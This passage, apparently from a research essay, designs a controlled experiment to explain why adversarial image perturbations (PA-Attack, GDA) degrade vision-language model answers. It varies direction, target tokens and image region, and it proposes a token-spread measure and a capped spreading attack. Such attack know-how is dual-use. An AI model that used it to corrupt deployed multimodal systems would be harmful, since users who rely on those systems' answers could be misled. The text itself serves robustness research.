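The published comparisons usually change several things together, as those of PA-Attack and GDA do. A decisive experiment would fix the model, the images, the distance measure, the starting noise, the budget at 4/255 and the number of rounds at 100. It would then vary three things independently:

- **Direction:** none, toward the average features of many photographs, or toward a random point in feature space.
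- **Target:** the class token or the patch tokens.
- **Region:** the whole image, a box around one object, or a background area of the same size.

This gives 18 attacks per image. The region has to limit which pixels may change, because the class token doesn't belong to any patch. The random direction tests whether any fixed destination would help or only one based on real images.

For each of 500 photographs, the researchers would ask eight questions about labelled attributes, such as an object's identity, colour, number, action or position. They would also ask for a caption and check whether it is still right about the attributes it described correctly before the attack. This would score captions and answers on the same scale, which CIDEr and VQA accuracy don't do. To find the floor for each type of question, they would ask the questions without an image and again with an unrelated photograph.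 They would then measure the damage to each attribute by the corrected score reduction rate, using that floor as the baseline.

They would also count the attributes lost in each photograph, which benchmark averages hide.

The experiment should also measure how widely each attack spreads its changes. If $d_j$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of token $j$, the effective number of changed tokens is

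$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j d_j\big)^2}{\sum_j d_j^2} .$$

The measure of spread equals 256 if all 256 tokens change equally, and 10 if ten tokens change equally and the others stay the same. PA-Attack's explanation treats spread as a mediator, in that guidance spoils more attributes by spreading the changes over more tokens.

A correlation between spread and damage wouldn't prove this, because guidance might affect both separately. Testing it would require an attack that spreads its changes without guiding them in a particular direction. One option is to maximise $\sum_j \min(d_j, 1)$. Turning a token past a right angle doesn't increase this sum, so the attack would then have to change other tokens. The cap shouldn't be much lower, since Loughzali and colleagues found that an attack can change nearly every token and do almost no harm if it stops too early.

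If this capped attack spoils as many attributes as the guided one at a similar spread, the damage depends on the spread, and a direction is just one way to produce it. If the guided attack still spoils more, the direction itself contributes, perhaps by targeting what distinguishes one image from others.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
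| The search changes too few tokens | Guidance and the cap both widen the spread and spoil more attributes | The spread widens but the same answers survive |
| The attack targets the wrong tokens | Patch-token attacks spoil more attributes in every region | Both targets do equal harm |
| The attack misses the relevant region | Attacking one object's box mainly spoils answers about that object | The background area does as much harm to those answers |
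| Guessing and scoring hide the damage | Captions and answers lose the same attributes once the floors are subtracted | Captions lose attributes that the model can still report when asked, without being able to guess them |

The experiment would also be large enough to detect an effect as small as the 2.8-point drop in VQAv2 score reported for guidance. If guidance changes whether an answer is correct in 20% of cases, in either direction, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points with 500 answers and about 0.7 points with 4,000. The error with 4,000 answers rises to roughly 1.1 points if answers about the same photograph have a correlation of 0.2.
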